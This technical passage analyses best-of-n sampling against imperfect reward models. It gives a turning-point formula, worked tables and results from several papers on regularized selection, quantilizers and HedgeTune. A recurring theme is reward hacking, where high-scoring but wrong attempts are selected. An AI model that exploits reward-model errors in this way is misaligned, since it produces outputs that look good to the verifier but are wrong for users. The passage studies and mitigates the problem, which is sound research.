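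Suppose the scores of correct attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong attempts follow one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). If correct attempts have the higher mean but wrong attempts have the wider spread, the correct side wins at first and the wrong side eventually overtakes it. Setting the two maxima equal, and ignoring the difference between np and n, gives the turning point

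n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

A mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4 give an n* of about 23. The formula is a rough estimate of where the two maxima meet, not the exact best n. To see the difference, let correct attempts have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, let wrong attempts have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4, and let p be 0.5. Numerical integration gives these accuracies for best-of-n:

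| Attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 23 | 65% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 18% |

The peak is at 7 attempts. With 10,000, the system does much worse than if it had returned its first attempt.

Accuracy falls because, beyond some point, attempts with higher scores are less likely to be correct. In this example, an attempt that scores 2 is correct 70% of the time, one that scores 4 is correct 48% of the time, and one that scores 6 only 5%. Softer selection can help in this situation. A random choice from the top quarter of a large pool is correct 68% of the time, however large the pool. That is far better than hard selection from 10,000 attempts, but only about one percentage point better than hard selection from 7.

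The turning point n* is very sensitive to the spread gap. Reducing the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 raises n* from 23 to about 270,000, so a developer who slightly misjudges the spreads could misjudge the best n by a factor of ten thousand.

If correct attempts instead have both the higher mean and the wider spread, accuracy rises towards 100% as n grows. If they have the lower mean but the wider spread, accuracy falls at first and then recovers. With any continuous score, going from one attempt to two raises accuracy if a random correct attempt outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, and lowers it if this happens less than half the time. This comparison doesn't measure the far tails of the score distributions.

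Even when the highest-scoring attempt is almost always correct for large enough n, the chance of failure falls slowly as n grows. With normally distributed scores, it falls roughly as a power of n, whereas with an exact verifier it falls exponentially, as (1 − p)^n. If the correct scores have 1.2 times the spread of the wrong ones, the main term falls as n^(−0.44), so ten times as many attempts cut the failures by a factor of about 2.8, ignoring slower-changing factors.

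### What six reward models did with the same attempts

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* tests this theory on the attempts that Brown and colleagues released, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Six reward models scored every attempt. Correct attempts had the higher average score in 89% of cases, and in 71% their scores also varied less. When both are true, accuracy should eventually fall as the number of attempts grows.

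Yet across all the problems, accuracy was still rising at 8,192 attempts for each of the four reward models with full results in the paper's appendix. Going from 32 attempts to 8,192 added between 2.8 and 6.0 percentage points. Accuracy fell in a subset of problems that the paper labels as reward hacking. On these, accuracy with one 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family dropped from 15.7% to 4.9%. The paper presumably labeled these problems this way because accuracy fell on them, so the overall figures better show how harmful extra attempts are.

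The theory is consistent with the overall rise if most turning points lie beyond 8,192 attempts, and the formula for n* suggests that some do. For the reward model RAMO on GSM8K, the paper's summary statistics imply a turning point of about 22 attempts. For the Skywork model on MATH attempts by Pythia-12B, the spreads are so similar that the implied turning point has over 300 digits. These estimates are rough because the scores are often far from normally distributed. RAMO's scores on GSM8K have a shorter upper tail than a normal distribution, so hard selection may be safer there than the formula implies.

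The paper also proposes a way to stop early without knowing which attempts are correct. The method fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far, assumes that the one with the higher mean represents correct attempts, and stops when the estimated n* falls below the number already drawn. With a limit of 8,192 attempts, this saved 21% to 32% of the computation. It changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points with three of the reward models and raised it by 0.7 points with the fourth. On the reward-hacking problems, it raised accuracy with the fourth model from 5.7% to 11.6%, but always stopping at 32 attempts would have given 19.0%.

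### A limit that vanishes when the reward is exact

Part of the loss is unavoidable, because no selection rule can correct errors it can't detect. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how large that part is. They define ε² as the average squared difference between the learned reward and the true reward, over attempts drawn from the base model. They then compare the system with a better rule and define C as that rule's average concentration ratio over the outputs it returns. They call C a coverage coefficient, but it isn't the share of problems solved. A rule that always returned a random correct attempt would have C = 1/p.

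For any C of at least 16, and for any selection rule, they prove that there is some pair of true and learned rewards for which the rule falls short of the better one by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

The two factors multiply because a reward model can be accurate on typical attempts but badly wrong on rare ones, which selection then makes common. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error over a rule's own outputs is at most √(C × ε²), with C now calculated for that rule. The lower limit is a quarter of that, so the estimate is tight up to a constant.

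In the earlier example, where a test accepts 1% of wrong attempts on a problem with p = 0.01, C is 100 and ε² is about 0.01, so the limit is about 25 percentage points. Best-of-n loses about 50 percentage points in this example.

When ε is zero, the limit is zero too. That is the exact-verifier case, in which nothing prevents a system from matching the better rule. The guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove for best-of-n has the same property. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with n at least C∞, its shortfall is at most a constant times

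exp(−n/C∞) + √(n × ε²)

Here C∞ is the better rule's largest concentration ratio, not its average. The first term is the risk of drawing too few attempts. On a right-or-wrong task C∞ is 1/p, so this term becomes exp(−np), which is close to the familiar (1 − p)^n. The second term is the risk of overoptimization, which grows with n. With an exact verifier it disappears for every n, so there is no reason to stop early or select less strictly. With any other verifier, the best n balances the two risks.

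### A rule that separates caution from sample size

In best-of-n, a small n is the only protection against a bad reward model, but a small n also means fewer correct attempts to find. Huang and colleagues propose a rule with a separate setting for caution, β. Each attempt with learned reward r gets the weight

max(0, (r − t)/β)

The threshold t is set so that the average weight equals 1. An attempt scoring below t has no chance of being selected. Above t, the chance rises linearly with the score, whereas in soft best-of-n it rises exponentially.

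Suppose four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, so the two lowest attempts get a weight of 0, the 0.6 attempt gets 1 and the best gets 3. The target probabilities are then 75% for returning the best attempt and 25% for returning the 0.6 attempt. With β = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.6 and the rule always selects the best attempt.

The system samples from these weights by going through its attempts one at a time, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returning the first it accepts. For a fixed β, the guaranteed performance doesn't get worse as n grows, and with the right β it matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. With an exact pass-or-fail score, the ideal version of the rule loses accuracy only where p is below β, much as a quantilizer does where p is below q.

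In general, best-of-n has a weaker guarantee than the regularized rule, because even with the best choice of n, its worst-case shortfall shrinks as ε^(2/3) rather than ε. If ε is 0.001, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001 before constants. But this gap arises only when a better rule favours some outputs much more strongly than others. On right-or-wrong tasks, which include most math and code benchmarks, returning a random correct attempt raises the probability of every correct output by the same factor, so C and C∞ are equal and a well-chosen n is already close to optimal.

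### Changing only the reward model

Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 answers per question from several small language models and scored the same answers with four reward models. This comes close to isolating the effect of the verifier's accuracy, although the reward models also differ in size and training data. The smallest, OASST, was built on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. On GSM8K, accuracy under OASST first rose above the single-attempt level, then fell below it as n grew.

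The next table gives the results for the base model Mistral-7B. Each figure is the change relative to single-attempt accuracy, so −12.1% means that selection lowered accuracy by about an eighth.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best of 8,192 | GSM8K, regularized | MATH, best of 8,192 | MATH, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
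| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| Armo-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

The regularized rule did much better than hard selection with the weakest reward model, but hard selection was clearly ahead with the strongest one on GSM8K. On MATH, the standard errors are roughly 7 to 12 points, so only the OASST difference is large enough to distinguish from noise.

The pattern on GSM8K held for the other three base models in the paper's tables. Under OASST, best-of-8,192 lost between 3% and 6%, and the regularized rule gained between 0.3% and 5.2%. Under Armo-RM, hard selection beat the regularized rule for all three, but only by about a percentage point. On one GSM8K question that the paper examines closely, the highest-scoring wrong answer under Armo-RM scored below the highest-scoring correct one. With enough attempts, hard selection would always get that question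 right, so regularization could only lower accuracy on it.

Changing the reward model improved accuracy more than changing the selection rule did. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, switching from OASST to Armo-RM raised the relative accuracy of hard selection by 76 percentage points, while the regularized rule improved on hard selection by at most 16 points.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment, though not on math or code. They used a reward model to score 60,000 responses by a small Pythia model to one summarization prompt. They defined the true reward as equal to this score except in the top few percent, where it fell as the score rose. Only the size of this faulty region varied between runs, and a larger region produced more reward hacking. With the top 5% faulty, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than hard selection from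 about 50 attempts onward. The chance that at least one attempt falls in the faulty region is 30% with seven attempts and 92% with fifty.

### Softer selection against a well-chosen n

Most of these comparisons are between a tuned soft rule and hard selection with a fixed, very large n. For each reward model in the table above, Huang and colleagues chose the best β but left n at 8,192. This exaggerates the soft rule's advantage when the reward model is poor. For Mistral-7B under OASST on GSM8K, returning the first attempt (n = 1) would have recovered 12 of the 16 points between the two rules.

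When n is chosen well, the advantage mostly disappears. Huang and colleagues report that the two methods then perform similarly on GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, which they attribute to the answers being simply right or wrong. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) say that tuned best-of-n mostly did better in those experiments, either getting better results or needing fewer samples. Block also co-wrote the paper by Huang and colleagues.

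Sriraman and Block also question the theory behind the regularized rule. Doubling every score changes ε² but doesn't change which attempt scores highest, so ε² is an awkward measure of a reward model's usefulness to best-of-n. They instead measure how often the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two random attempts is better. They judge a system by its win rate, the probability that its answer beats a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting half. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal in both answer quality and the number of samples it needs, and the earlier regularized rule can be much worse than a new one they propose.

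On a right-or-wrong task, win rate gives no information beyond accuracy, because a system with accuracy A has a win rate of ½ + (A − p)/2 against one with accuracy p. The new result therefore matters mainly for open-ended tasks such as dialogue. Best-of-n can still suffer from reward hacking at large n in the paper's setting, so the paper proposes a new rule whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

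Choosing n well requires some information about the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves steadily in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point, so a search for the best n can't get stuck on a false peak. Their method, HedgeTune, looks for this point using a set of attempts with both learned and true scores. It converts each learned score to a percentile u and finds the n at which

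average over u of [true reward × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1)] = 0

The middle factor changes sign at u = exp(−1/n), which is about the 90th percentile for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. A small increase in n moves probability from attempts below that percentile to attempts above it. The best n is where this shift stops increasing the true reward.

HedgeTune can choose the temperature for soft best-of-n as well as choosing n. Khalaf and colleagues tested both on 800 general instructions, with 12,600 responses to each. They trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward. In the runs where hard selection eventually lowered the true reward, a well-chosen temperature or n reached the peak and avoided the later fall. When a learned reward disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the learned reward and sample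 from the base model. The experiments measured reward, so they don't show how much accuracy HedgeTune would recover on a math benchmark.

Developers who have enough true scores to tune a soft rule can use them to tune n instead, and a smaller n also saves computation. The better argument for a soft rule is that the turning point varies by problem, so a single n for a whole benchmark will be too large for some problems and too small for others. Huang and colleagues make this point and found that performance degraded less at large n with their rule than with best-of-n, across a range of values of β.

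But the rule usually needed a tuned β to avoid the fall in accuracy entirely. The quantilizer also needs tuning in the example with normal scores, where a random choice from the top quarter of the attempts is right 68% of the time and one from the top hundredth only 54%.
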